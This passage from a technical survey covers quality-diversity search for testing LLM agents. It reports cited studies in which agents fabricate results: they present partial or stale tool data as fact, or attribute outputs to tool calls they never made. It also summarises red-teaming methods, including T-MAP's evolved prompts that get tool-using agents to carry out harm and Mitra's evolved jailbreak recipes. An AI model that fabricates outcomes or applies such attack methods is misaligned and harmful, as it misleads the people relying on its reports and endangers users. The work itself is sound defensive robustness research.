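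The comparison also favours QDRT because the classifiers that measured coverage had helped to set its reward. Its attackers could learn what GPT-4.1 tends to label as slang, while the GFlowNets attacker was not rewarded for doing so. Relabelling the final prompts with a different classifier, or having people label a sample, would show how much of QDRT's advantage depends on this.

### Feeding rollouts back into the search

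*T-MAP* (March 2026) applies the idea to tool-using agents. The attacks are still prompts from a malicious user, but the agent must now carry out the harm through its tools, not just give a harmful answer. The experiments used five sets of tools: Slack, Gmail, a web browser, a file system and a program that runs code. A judge model sorted each rollout into one of four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls produced errors, it did part of the harm, or it did all of it. Only attacks at the last level count as realised.

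*T-MAP*'s archive crosses eight risk categories with eight attack styles, giving 64 cells. As in Rainbow Teaming, the mutator writes a prompt for a chosen cell, and the prompt competes for that cell. *T-MAP* adds two ways for rollouts to guide the mutator.

Another language model examines the rollout of a successful parent to explain why the attack worked, and the rollout of the target cell's current prompt to explain why it fell short. The search also builds a graph of tool calls, which records how often each step from one tool to the next succeeded or failed, and why. The mutator can then avoid plans that tend to end in errors.

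The main tests attacked an agent based on GPT-5-mini, with a budget of 300 prompts for each set of tools, or fewer than five per cell. The table gives averages over the five sets of tools for the prompts in the final archives.

| Method | Starting point for a new prompt | Learns from rollouts | Realised | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | None | No | 1.9% | 87.8% |
| Repeated fresh attempts | None | No | 10.0% | 63.1% |
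| Iterative refinement | The same cell's prompt | Yes | 15.6% | 50.3% |
| Standard evolution | A successful prompt, usually from another cell | No | 32.5% | 23.1% |
| T-MAP | A successful prompt, usually from another cell | Yes | 57.8% | 12.5% |

Standard evolution, which follows the design of Rainbow Teaming, realised about twice as many attacks overall as refinement within a cell, even though refinement had rollouts to learn from. This is further evidence for stepping stones, this time with agents that use tools. But refinement did better on Gmail (15.6% to 10.9%) and in the browser (7.8% to 3.1%). T-MAP had the highest rate on all five sets, and its smallest lead was about eight points, in code execution.

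Both additions appear to matter. In an ablation, the full method realised 58.4% of attacks, compared with 45.7% without the graph and 49.8% without the diagnosis. Removing the graph also raised the share of attacks that ended in tool errors from 11% to 20%.

The rollouts affect how the search writes and scores prompts, but not which cell each prompt goes in. The judge receives each prompt's intended risk category and style, so it may detect when the harm is of the wrong kind, but it doesn't move the prompt to a better cell.

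Even correct labels would not guarantee varied behaviour. *T-MAP* acknowledges that an attacker could cover most of the grid by applying different styles to the same sequence of tool calls, so it also counts distinct successful sequences. A program can log these sequences without a classifier, and a developer could use them as a behaviour-side axis, for example by grouping rollouts by the last tool the agent called.

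### Labels taken from a recipe

A third approach makes the label part of the item. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (June 2026), Mitra evolved short recipes for attacks instead of the attack text. A recipe names a main strategy (such as role play or an appeal to authority), an optional second strategy, a way of encoding the text, and a persona. A program uses fixed templates to turn the recipe into a prompt. The archive's axes are the main strategy, the encoding and the length of the finished prompt. Each axis has six values, which gives 216 cells.

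The program copies the first two labels from the recipe and measures the third by counting, so it needs no classifier and can't mistake one encoding for another. The labels can still mislead, because the grid has no axis for the second strategy. If a prompt combines a hypothetical scenario with a direct demand, its cell records only the strategy listed first, even if the second one made the prompt work.

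The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7%. The number of filled cells stopped growing after about 20 of the 30 generations, so a lack of time does not seem to explain the empty ones. The length axis may be the cause. Every attack wraps the same placeholder request in fixed templates, so the strategy and the encoding largely determine how long the prompt is. The number of filled cells also equals the number of pairs of strategy and encoding. Mitra does not test this explanation, but if it is right, the axis fails the test of reachable cells, because most combinations of strategy, encoding and length cannot occur.

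The study is small, with 30 recipes per generation, and its quality score is crude. A program searches each answer for refusal phrases and assigns one of a few fixed scores. A manual check of 50 answers suggested that it misclassified about 12%. With so few possible scores, most candidates tie with the elite, and the first to reach a cell keeps it. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score for every strategy was 0.4, the score for an ambiguous answer. The archive was therefore uninformative about this model despite its reliable labels, because the scores did not distinguish better attacks from worse ones.

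Faults that a program injects resemble these recipes, while faults that a language model writes need a check like QDRT's. In both cases, the agent's reaction has to be read from the rollout.

### Learned descriptors

All four grids depend on categories that people chose beforehand, which Samvelyan and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. AURORA, an algorithm Antoine Cully introduced for robots in 2019, learns the descriptor from data instead. It tries a first batch of items and records raw observations from each, such as the path of an object the robot moves. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each record into a few numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. These numbers become the item's descriptor, and items with similar numbers compete. As the search finds new behaviour, AURORA retrains the network and recalculates every stored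 item's descriptor.

For the booking agent, the record could be the sequence of tool calls and returns in a rollout. A learned descriptor might separate failures that nobody had thought to list. The reservation on the wrong date, which fitted no row of the nine-cell grid, would have a position in the learned space. Unreachable cells would also be less of a problem, because the network learns its space from behaviour that has occurred.

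Learned descriptors are harder to interpret than hand-made ones. In a hand-made grid, a developer might see from an empty cell that the search has found no permanent timeout. An empty region between 0.2 and 0.4 on a learned axis has no such meaning, and the developer can't easily direct a mutator to fill it. Retraining the descriptors also moves the stored items, so coverage figures from different weeks may not be comparable.

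A learned axis can also fail the remedy test. An autoencoder preserves whatever helps it reconstruct the record, which may be the length of the run or the traveller's destination rather than the cause of the failure. The prompt embeddings that Song and colleagues examined had a similar bias, reflecting an attack's topic far more than its strategy. Running every fault on the same task would remove some of this irrelevant variation.

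A developer can also use the two kinds of descriptor in turn. A learned archive groups the rollouts, a person reads a few from each group, and any group that needs its own remedy becomes a named category in the grid. The grid stays readable and can gain categories that nobody listed at the start, but this requires a person to read rollouts from every group.

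## Descriptor axes for the faults of tool-using agents

A grid of tool faults needs categories before the search starts. Several studies have sorted tool failures for benchmarks or training, and their categories are a natural starting point. These categories differ mainly because the researchers looked for failures in different places.

### Published classifications

*AgentRobustBench* sorts disturbances by which of four parts of the agent's loop they affect. It describes tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent acting in a world it can only partly observe. The hidden state includes what the user wants, how each tool works, and whether each service is running.

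| Part | Definition | Disturbances in the benchmark | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent can read: the request, the tool descriptions and earlier tool returns | Typing errors and rewording | Under 5 points |
| Action | The tool call that the agent chooses, with its arguments | Duplicate or similar tools to choose from | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | How the call changes the hidden state, and so what the agent observes next | An error in place of the first tool return | About 30 points |
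| Reward | How good the call was, which may include its cost and speed | Misleading tool names and descriptions | About 40 points |

The drops come from 21 models on 199 single-turn tasks. They show where agents are fragile, but the four parts would make a poor axis for tool faults because only the transition disturbances change what a tool returns. A stale fare would count as an observation fault, since the agent reads it, but none of the benchmark's 22 disturbances makes a tool return a normal-looking wrong value. The small drop for observation therefore doesn't apply to stale fares.

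The six transition disturbances are timeouts, rate limits, authentication errors, server errors, malformed data, and a message that a parameter is no longer valid. Accuracy differed little between them. One likely reason is that the benchmark injects each error only at the first call and gives full credit for a correct second call. Retrying therefore fixes all six, even the authentication error, which would normally persist until someone supplied the right credentials.

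#### Failures that people reported

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) starts from problems that developers had discussed in public. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 projects that offer tools through MCP and used a language model to classify each one. About three quarters described no failure.

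The classification divides failures into two types. In a timing failure, the tool responds late or not at all. In a content failure, the tool returns an explicit error message, a slightly wrong value, a seriously wrong value, or data that breaks the agreed format (a schema violation). A separate label records persistence. A permanent failure recurs at every call until someone fixes it, a transient one passes without help, and an intermittent one comes and goes.

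Of the 13,824 failures with both labels, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were other content failures and 10% were timing failures. About 91% were permanent, 8% intermittent and less than 1% transient. Iannillo and colleagues note that people tend to report problems that persist and that others can reproduce, so cases where a tool fails once and then works are probably far more common in operation than in these reports.

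#### Failures in the logs

*Agent-Reflex* lists a remedy for each of the eight families into which it sorted its logged errors.

| Family | Share of labels | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6% | Wait and retry, then switch to another server |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | Renew its credentials or ask for access |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether anything changed, then retry or ask for less |
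| Missing resource | 10.5% | Look up the correct name |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | Correct the call |
| General execution error | 8.3% | Read the error before choosing a remedy |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | Wait, or combine several requests |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Treat it as temporary unless it recurs |

One return can belong to several families, so the percentages are shares of all labels. Unavailable servers, timeouts, rate limits and network errors make up 53% of labels. The main response to all four is to wait and try again, so an archive could merge them and lose little. Timeouts need one extra precaution, because the call may have taken effect before the time ran out. This matters for *pay* but not for *search*, which is a reason to record what the tool does on a separate axis.

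Faults that return no error are missing from these families. The 153,190 logged returns without an error may have included outdated prices, incomplete lists, and bookings that a tool confirmed but never made. Developers' reports include some wrong values, but only those that somebody noticed. An archive built on either source alone would have few or no cells for the faults that are hardest to detect.

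### Five axes

There seems to be no published MAP-Elites archive of operational tool faults. The closest is *T-MAP*, but its cells describe attack prompts by risk category and style. The five axes below are therefore a proposal that combines published classifications with results from fault-injection experiments, and nobody has tested them together.

| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| What the fault alters | Request, value, format, timing, access, effect |
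| How visible it is | Explicit error; truncated or empty; plausible but wrong |
| How long it lasts | Once; on and off; until the agent changes its action; the whole run |
| What the tool does | Read, reversible write, irreversible write, check |
| How the agent responds | Recovers, retries blindly, gives up, fabricates, repeats a side effect |

A program that injects faults can assign the first four labels before the run, but the fifth has to come from the rollouts. Severity and position in the task could also serve as axes, since a fare can be wrong by 1 or by 100 and a fault can occur at the first call or the last.

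#### What the fault alters

The six values look like this for the booking agent:

- **Request:** the agent searches for flights to Paris, but *search* receives "Lyon".
- **Value:** *price* returns yesterday's fare.
- **Format:** *pay* returns its confirmation under an unfamiliar label.
- **Timing:** *search* hangs until the call times out.
- **Access:** *book* refuses the call because it has received too many.
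- **Effect:** *book* reports success but reserves no seat.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compared several of these fault types under controlled conditions. Each test recorded a clean run, then replayed it with only one tool return changed. Five agents each faced ten scenarios per fault type. An agent passed if it handled the fault properly, for example by reporting an error or warning that a figure might be out of date, even if it did not complete the task.

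| Fault | Passed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Changed format | 50 |
| Error from the tool | 47 |
| Permission denied | 44 |
| Timeout | 43 |
| Contradictory data | 26 |
| Stale data | 25 |
| Answer to a different question | 23 |
| Empty return | 21 |

The faults also needed different remedies. On the weakest agent, an automatic retry raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. The pass rate for stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 with every mitigation Mazumder and Lia tried. An archive that merged timeouts with stale data could therefore lose a weakness that retrying doesn't fix. However, each fault type had only ten scenarios, and Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios with bad data themselves.

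Altered requests need their own evidence because the tool correctly answers the wrong question. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in the agent's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as another city or a date 180 days away, and paired each faulty run with a clean run of the same task and model. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the share of wrong results was 52.4% in the clean runs and 74.5% in the faulty ones. In pairs where the agent's calls ran without errors, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points.

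An altered request can be easier for the agent to detect than an altered value. If the agent asked for flights to another city and *search* returns flights to Lyon, it can compare the destination with its request. To detect yesterday's fare, it needs a date on the return or a second source. Gurram did not compare the two kinds of fault, so this difference is only a reason to try the category.

The experiment also shows how much a fault's quality can depend on the scoring method. Gurram's main measure was a program that checked calls, results and answers against the correct ones. On the same pairs, a panel of three language models estimated that the fault raised errors by only 2.5 points, because its reference texts described the tasks without giving the answers. In an archive that used this panel, a serious fault would have scored as almost harmless.

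#### How visible the fault is

The faults in AgentCheck differ both in what they alter and in how easily the agent can notice them. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) separated these two properties. Its test system uses real files, databases and a local web server, and a judge model compared each final answer with the known correct one. In one experiment, the same tool failed at the same point for the same length of time, and only what it returned varied. Four agents each attempted 27 tasks three times per condition, for a total of 324 runs per condition.

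| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| An empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

An agent fabricates when it presents a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and fails honestly when it gives no result or says that it couldn't get the data. Agents fabricated more than twice as often with partial data as with a refusal. For example, one agent received half of the sales records, added them up and reported 32,000 as the total revenue, when the true total was 48,750. The effect was much smaller for the weakest model, which fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a refusal.

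In these results, an empty return led to fabrication about as often as a refusal did, but a shortened list that looked complete led to it far more often, so the shortened list belongs under "plausible but wrong". The middle category should hold only returns in which the gap is visible, such as an empty list or a record that breaks off halfway. It is still worth keeping separate from explicit errors. AgentCheck's agents did worse on empty returns than on any other operational fault, because the test was whether they treated an empty return as missing data rather than as proof that nothing existed.

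The visibility of a fault also determines which remedies work. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction never to invent values that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the tool denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% when it returned partial data. An agent that hasn't detected the gap has no cue to apply the instruction. Kaynar and colleagues also had a stronger model monitor the agent and step in after errors. This reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the monitor never acted because there was no error to trigger it.

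Iannillo and colleagues do not report scores for each fault type, but they counted the faulty calls in each run. Runs with permanently wrong values averaged 7.5 faulty calls, compared with 4.2 for runs with permanent error messages. This is what one would expect if agents keep working with bad data but stop sooner when they see errors.

#### How long the fault lasts

A fault's persistence should matter because the agent's best response depends on it. The agent should retry after a fault that occurs once, try something else if the fault depends on its action, and report the problem if nothing will work. Direct evidence is limited, though. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired in Iannillo and colleagues' runs were transient or intermittent, too few to compare.

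Kaynar and colleagues' main experiment covered nine kinds of fault in 2,100 runs, but each kind had a fixed persistence.

| Fault | Clears on retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Locked database | Half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Missing resource | Never | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
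| Failed command | Never | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Malformed data | Never | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Partial data | Never | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Login required | Never | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | Never | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The three temporary faults did not form a distinct group in the results, so persistence alone does not explain the outcomes. Agents did as well with a missing resource, which no retry could restore, as with a network error. The figures for partial data understate its effect, because in about a third of those runs the fault never fired or had nothing to remove.

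A smaller experiment by the same researchers gives better evidence. Permission errors normally lasted for the whole run because the system stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. The researchers lifted this restriction on the same 24 tasks, so the fault lasted only until the agent repaired it. DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, went from 9.7% correct answers to 81.9%. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved only from 0% to 4.2%. Letting an agent end a fault by acting differently can therefore change the result greatly, provided that the agent finds the right action.

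Agents often seem unable to judge a fault's persistence. Iannillo and colleagues read their larger model's reasoning and found no case where it correctly told a permanent error from a passing one. The model usually guessed that it had used the wrong parameters, then varied them or tried a similar tool. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest series was 12 calls.

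A cleaner test would take one fault, such as a timeout on *search*, and vary only when it ends. This axis would allow that comparison through its four values: after one call, after several calls, after a change of query, or never.

#### What the tool does

A read returns information without changing anything, while a write changes something, reversibly or not. In the running example, *search* and *price* are reads, *book* is a reversible write if the agent can cancel the reservation, and *pay* is an irreversible write. A check is a read that the agent uses to find out whether an earlier write worked. The booking agent would need a fifth tool for this, such as one that lists past payments.

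Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how different writes respond to a retry. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. In the experiment, the tool carried out a write, but its reply was lost or delayed, and the software that ran the agent's calls retried the write. The write either added an alert to a list, created or overwrote a support ticket, or moved a case to its next stage only if the case was still at the previous stage.

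Whether the same fault produced a duplicate depended on which write it affected. Three simple versions of the software each repeated the alert in all 16 trials and the ticket update in all 17. None repeated the change of stage in any of 17 trials, because the tool rejected the second attempt. The counts were identical for lost and delayed replies and on Windows and Linux.

For the booking agent, *pay* resembles the alert because a second call charges the card again. Overwriting the traveller's email address resembles the ticket update because a second write leaves the result unchanged. Xu counted both as repeated effects. The study did not compare reversible with irreversible writes, but its results suggest another way to divide the category, by whether a repeat does harm. A developer who cares mainly about double payments may prefer that division.

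The study also gives a reason to treat checks separately. A more elaborate version of the software gave every action a fixed identity so that the tool could detect and ignore repeats, and it produced no duplicates. When Xu switched off the step that queried the tool for the outcome, there were still no duplicates, but the software could no longer determine whether the write had taken place. This happened in all 100 trials on Linux and all 99 completed trials on Windows. A faulty check could affect the booking agent in a similar way. The agent might avoid paying twice but be unable to tell the traveller whether the payment went through.

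These results concern software, not an agent's judgement, because Xu recorded the models' proposed actions beforehand and replayed them in every trial. A model responding live to a lost reply might check before trying again, or reword the request so that the tool no longer recognises it as a repeat.

#### How the agent responds

The last axis describes what the agent usually does under the fault:

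- **Recovers:** it completes the task.
- **Retries blindly:** it repeats the same call although retrying can't help.
- **Gives up:** it stops although a solution exists.
- **Fabricates:** it presents a false result as true, whether it invented the result or relied on bad data.
- **Repeats a side effect:** it performs a write again when once was enough, for instance by paying twice.

Across Kaynar and colleagues' nine faults, these responses depended partly on the fault. Denied permission led to honest failure in 78% of runs and fabrication in 15%, while partial data led to honest failure in 22% and fabrication in 38%. But the type of fault explained only about 6% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the choice of model explained about 4%. Most of the variation was between runs with the same fault or the same model, so a developer can't safely infer the response from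 the other labels.

Changing the agent framework can also move a fault to another cell, even if the model and the fault stay the same. Iannillo and colleagues ran the same two models in three frameworks and recorded what the agent did after each of 1,302 faulty calls. In one framework, which plans several steps at a time, the agent switched to a different tool after 68% of the faults. In the other two, it did so after only 33%, and it stopped using tools and wrote its answer after 44% and 49%.

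Some fabrication is unrelated to faults. Gurram found that, depending on the model, up to 42.5% of runs contained results that the agent attributed to a tool without having run any call. This is another reason to compare faulty rollouts with clean ones.

One rollout can also show several responses. For example, the agent might retry *pay* blindly, charge the card twice, and then tell the traveller that it paid once. A fixed priority order determines which response labels the rollout. The order could rank responses from most to least harmful: "repeats a side effect", "fabricates", "retries blindly" and "gives up". The fault's label is the most common label across its rollouts.

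### From 1,440 cells to a usable grid

The full grid has

6 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 cells

and testing one fault per cell over eight rollouts takes 1,440 × 8 = 11,520 rollouts. Even that leaves no room for competition, since each cell receives only one candidate. A second candidate per cell would double the cost.

The fifth axis, the agent's response, makes the grid even harder to fill. A search can choose any of the 288 combinations of the first four labels in advance, but it has to run the agent to learn the response. If a timeout on *pay* leads the agent to pay twice, that timeout fills one cell. The cells for the four other responses to the same combination stay empty until the search finds timeouts that produce those responses.

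#### Dropping impossible cells

Many combinations can't occur. Six rules remove more than a third of the grid.

| Rule | Cells removed |
|---|---|
| A refusal of access is always an explicit error | 160 |
| Only a write can have an altered effect | 120 |
| An altered value is never an explicit error, because an error message contains no value | 80 |
| A late or missing return is not a plausible wrong one | 80 |
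| A plausible return gives the agent no failed call to retry blindly | 56 |
| If a fault occurs only once, the first retry ends it | 36 |

This leaves 908 cells and 7,264 rollouts. Some of the rules depend on how the developer defines the categories. For example, a service might return an empty list instead of a refusal, and the first rule then requires the developer to file this fault under altered values. The program should apply the rules before it runs the agent, so that the search never targets the cells they exclude.

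The number of cells also depends on the available tools. If the booking agent can't look up past payments or reservations, it has no checks, and another 200 cells disappear.

#### Merging values

Descriptor values can share a category if they have the same remedy. The remedy for both one-off and intermittent faults is to retry, so merging them leaves three kinds of persistence. These match the three behaviours that *Bench2Robust* builds into its rollouts: retrying, switching to another tool, and giving up.

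"Recovers" is also a poor category because it largely repeats the failure rate, which already serves as the quality score. An archive of failures can leave it out and label each fault by its most common kind of failure.

Evidence can also justify splitting a category. If empty and broken-off returns turn out to cause different failures, as Kaynar and colleagues found for empty and partial returns, the middle category of visibility should be split in two.

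#### Using three axes and recording the rest

The most practical choice is a grid with two or three axes, with the remaining labels stored alongside each fault. Visibility has the strongest evidence behind it. Persistence determines whether the agent should retry, and the type of tool determines whether a retry can do damage. With three kinds of persistence, these axes make

3 × 3 × 4 = 36 cells

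and ten candidates per cell at eight rollouts each take 2,880 rollouts. That is a quarter of the cost of testing one fault in every cell of the full grid, and it lets faults compete. Retesting the 36 elites over 20 new rollouts each would add 720.

The easiest axis to leave out is what the fault alters, because it partly overlaps with visibility. If the agent will train on the faults, its response is better recorded than used as an axis, since the training is meant to change that response. For a one-off test of a fixed agent, a developer might reasonably use the response as an axis instead of persistence.

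An axis protects variety by giving separate cells to faults that differ along it, which a recorded label does not do. For example, a stale fare and a fare in the wrong currency are both plausible but wrong returns from a read. If they last equally long, they compete for one cell and the archive drops the weaker one, even though an agent needs different habits to catch each. The developer can reduce this loss by keeping every fault the search tested, with all five labels and its rollouts. The developer can then sort these faults into a different grid without running the agent again, although the collection will still reflect the grid that guided the search.

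Another option is to keep all five axes but require only that every pair of values from different axes appears together in at least one fault. This takes far fewer faults than filling every cell.

### Three awkward faults

Some faults are difficult to file even with clear definitions. In the table below, the responses are examples of what an agent might do.

| Fault | Alters | Visibility | Lasts | Tool | Response |
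|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pay* charges the card, then times out | Timing | Explicit error | Once | Irreversible write | Repeats a side effect |
| *Book* reserves the wrong date and returns a normal-looking reference | Effect | Plausible but wrong | Whole run | Reversible write | Fabricates |
| *Pay* charges the card and times out, and the list of payments doesn't yet show the charge | Timing and value | Explicit error and plausible but wrong | Once, for both | Irreversible write and check | Repeats a side effect |

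The timeout on *pay* could come before or after the card is charged. The first four labels and the message the agent sees would be the same in both cases. An agent that always retries completes the payment after the early timeout but pays twice after the late one, so the response axis separates them. In a grid without that axis, the late timeout would probably fill the cell they shared because it causes more failures. Losing the early timeout would matter little, since an agent that checks for the charge before retrying can handle both.

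The reservation for the wrong date could be classed as an altered request or an altered effect. It is an altered request if the injecting program changes the date before the call reaches *book*, and an altered effect if the tool receives the right date but reserves another. Either way, the traveller ends up with the same reservation and the agent receives the same reference. The simplest rule is to label each fault by where the program intervenes, which is always known. But this puts one weakness in two cells, so a developer may prefer to treat every altered write request as an altered effect.

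The third fault combines a timeout with an out-of-date list of past payments. A careful agent that sees the timeout checks the list, finds no charge, and pays again. Neither of the fault's two sets of labels describes what went wrong, because the agent would have coped with the timeout if the list had been up to date.

Before adding a compound fault to the archive, the developer should run each part alone. Suppose the agent pays twice in one of eight rollouts with only the timeout, in none with only the delayed list, and in six with both. The compound is then worth keeping, because it causes double payments much more often than either part alone. If the timeout alone had caused double payments in six rollouts, the developer could store the timeout in its own cell and discard the compound.

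The compound fault also has to leave the task solvable. If neither the list nor any other tool ever showed the charge, even a perfect agent couldn't know whether to pay again. If the list is out of date only the first time the agent checks it, an agent that waits and checks again will find the charge.

A grid for compound faults would be far too large. After impossible combinations are removed, the first four axes leave 200 combinations, which form 19,900 different pairs. Testing each pair with eight rollouts would take 159,200 rollouts. A separate short list is more realistic. It would hold only compounds that cause more failures than either fault alone, and would record the labels of both faults. The length of that list is unknown. Mazumder and Lia injected one fault at a time, and Kaynar and colleagues gave each run a single kind of fault.

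## Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of an archive's coverage is the share of its cells that are filled. A filled cell can mean that the search tried a fault there, that the agent failed there, or that the agent failed there and retraining has since fixed the failure. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, distinguish these meanings and work out what can be proved from each. Their experiments concern process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning, rather than tool faults, but their definitions and theorems apply to any archive of failures.

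### Three kinds of coverage and the QD-score

For a grid of M cells:

visited coverage = |V| / M

failure coverage = |F| / M

repaired coverage = |R| / M

QD-score = Σ q_c, summed over all filled cells c

V is the set of cells where the search tried at least one valid fault. F contains the cells whose elite makes the agent fail more often than a chosen threshold. R contains the cells where, after retraining, the developer can show that no fault makes the agent fail more often than a stated bound ε. The quality of the elite in cell c is q_c.

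The table uses invented numbers to apply these to the booking agent's nine-cell grid after a longer search. The agent fails about one run in eight without any fault, so the threshold for a failure is well above that rate, at 0.30. The bound ε is 0.20.

| Cell | Valid faults tried | Elite's failure rate | Upper bound after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, once | 30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Timeout, until the agent changes its action | 25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
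| Timeout, permanent | 0 | – | – |
| Stale price, once | 12 | 0.15 | Not tested |
| Stale price, until the agent changes its action | 0 | – | – |
| Stale price, permanent | 40 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Changed field name, once | 3 | 0.05 | Not tested |
| Changed field name, until the agent changes its action | 8 | 0.25 | Not tested |
| Changed field name, permanent | 35 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Visited coverage is 7/9 (78%), failure coverage is 4/9 (44%), and repaired coverage is 2/9 (22%). A developer could truthfully report any of the three as the grid's coverage.

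The QD-score is 2.60 out of a possible 9, but a very different archive, with four elites that each have a failure rate of 0.65 and five empty cells, would have the same score. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (Flageat, Allard et al., 2022) distinguishes such cases with an archive profile, which counts the elites at or above each level of quality.

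| Minimum failure rate | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elites in the archive above | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Elites in the archive with four equal faults | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When quality runs from 0 to 1, the area under this curve equals the QD-score. Lucky evaluations inflate the whole curve. When Flageat and colleagues retested the elites of a simulated walking robot, coverage and QD-score fell by up to 80%.

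Failure coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Shihab and Afrin take a correct solution to a maths problem, change the final answer to a wrong one, and edit the text to raise the reward model's score. Their archive has 25 cells, for five kinds of edit at five sizes, and any rise in the score counts as a success. Against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search succeeded in 40% of the cells and raised the score by up to 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against a model from RLHFlow, it succeeded in every cell but never raised the score by more than about 0.005. The model with 100% failure coverage was therefore far less vulnerable, and a threshold of 0.01 would have cut its coverage to zero.

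### Why an empty cell is ambiguous

A map that shows only failures would leave five of the booking agent's nine cells blank, for different reasons. The search never proposed a stale price that lasts until the agent changes its action. It proposed permanent timeouts, but each one made the booking impossible and failed the validity check. In the other three cells, it tried valid faults and the agent handled them.

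To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a log of how many faults the search proposed, rejected and tried in each cell. The number of trials matters because a few harmless faults are weak evidence of robustness. If 20 faults drawn independently from one cell all turn out to be harmless, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such faults are harmful. With three faults, as in the cell for a field name that changes once, the limit is 63%. These limits don't account for noise in the rollouts, and they assume independent draws, which a search that mutates its own elites doesn't make.

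It may be impossible to prove that a cell can't be filled. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in software testing, where no general method can decide whether any test could reach a given piece of code. Analysing the program gives only an upper limit on how much code is reachable. The rules that reduced the five-axis fault grid from 1,440 cells to 908 likewise remove only the combinations that someone recognised as impossible. Even so, 454 filled cells are 32% of the full grid but 50% of the reduced one. Cells that no recipe could fill may also explain the low coverage of Mitra's archive of attack recipes.

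A broken measurement can also look like robustness. When Shihab and Afrin tried to attack a third reward model, Skywork-o1, their software failed to read its scores and returned zero every time, so no attack appeared to raise the score in any cell. They excluded the run. A fault injector that never injects a fault would also produce a map showing no failures.

### What a repaired share can prove

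Suppose retraining has repaired a share ρ of the cells, so that no fault in them makes the agent fail more often than ε. Let U be the worst failure rate in the other cells before retraining. Retraining can also make the agent worse at faults it did not practise. For instance, an agent that learns to retry after every timeout may start paying twice. Let ζ be the largest such increase in the unrepaired cells. Shihab and Afrin's finite-cell theorem gives three limits:

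worst cell ≤ max(ε, U + ζ)

average over cells ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ)

share of cells above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

The proof splits the grid into repaired and unrepaired cells. Each repaired cell has a rate of at most ε by assumption, and each unrepaired cell has a rate of at most its old rate plus the increase. Taking the maximum over both groups gives the first line, and averaging gives the second. The third line holds because only unrepaired cells can exceed ε.

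Suppose a developer has repaired 96 cells out of 100 to a failure rate of at most 0.05 and knows nothing about the other four. U is the true worst rate, not the worst that the search has found, so the developer has to allow for a failure rate of 1 in each of the other four. The average is then at most 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.088, and at most 4% of the cells exceed 0.05. But the agent could still fail every time under some fault in one of those four cells.

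Shihab and Afrin show that greater coverage does not necessarily reduce the worst-case failure rate. Suppose the worst failure rate is 0.70 in each of 100 cells, and the developer repairs 99 of them perfectly, with no side effects. Coverage has risen from zero to 99%, but the worst case is still 0.70 because of the last cell. No formula that uses the covered share alone can therefore guarantee any reduction.

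The average over cells can also mislead, because some kinds of fault are much more common in practice than others. A version of the theorem weights each cell by how often its faults occur. If 99 cells are at 0.05 and one is at 1, the plain average is about 0.06. If that one cell accounts for 30% of the faults the agent meets, the weighted average is 0.335.

#### The 576-cell field

Shihab and Afrin checked the theorem on an artificial 24-by-24 grid whose cells had known severities. The severities formed a few smooth hills on a mostly low plain, with a little noise and a maximum of 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid by moving one cell at a time. At each checkpoint, the researchers lowered the severity of every cell it had visited to 0.017 and left the rest unchanged. The last column below shows what the worst case would be if it shrank in proportion to coverage.

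| Evaluations | Coverage | Worst remaining cell | If proportional to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

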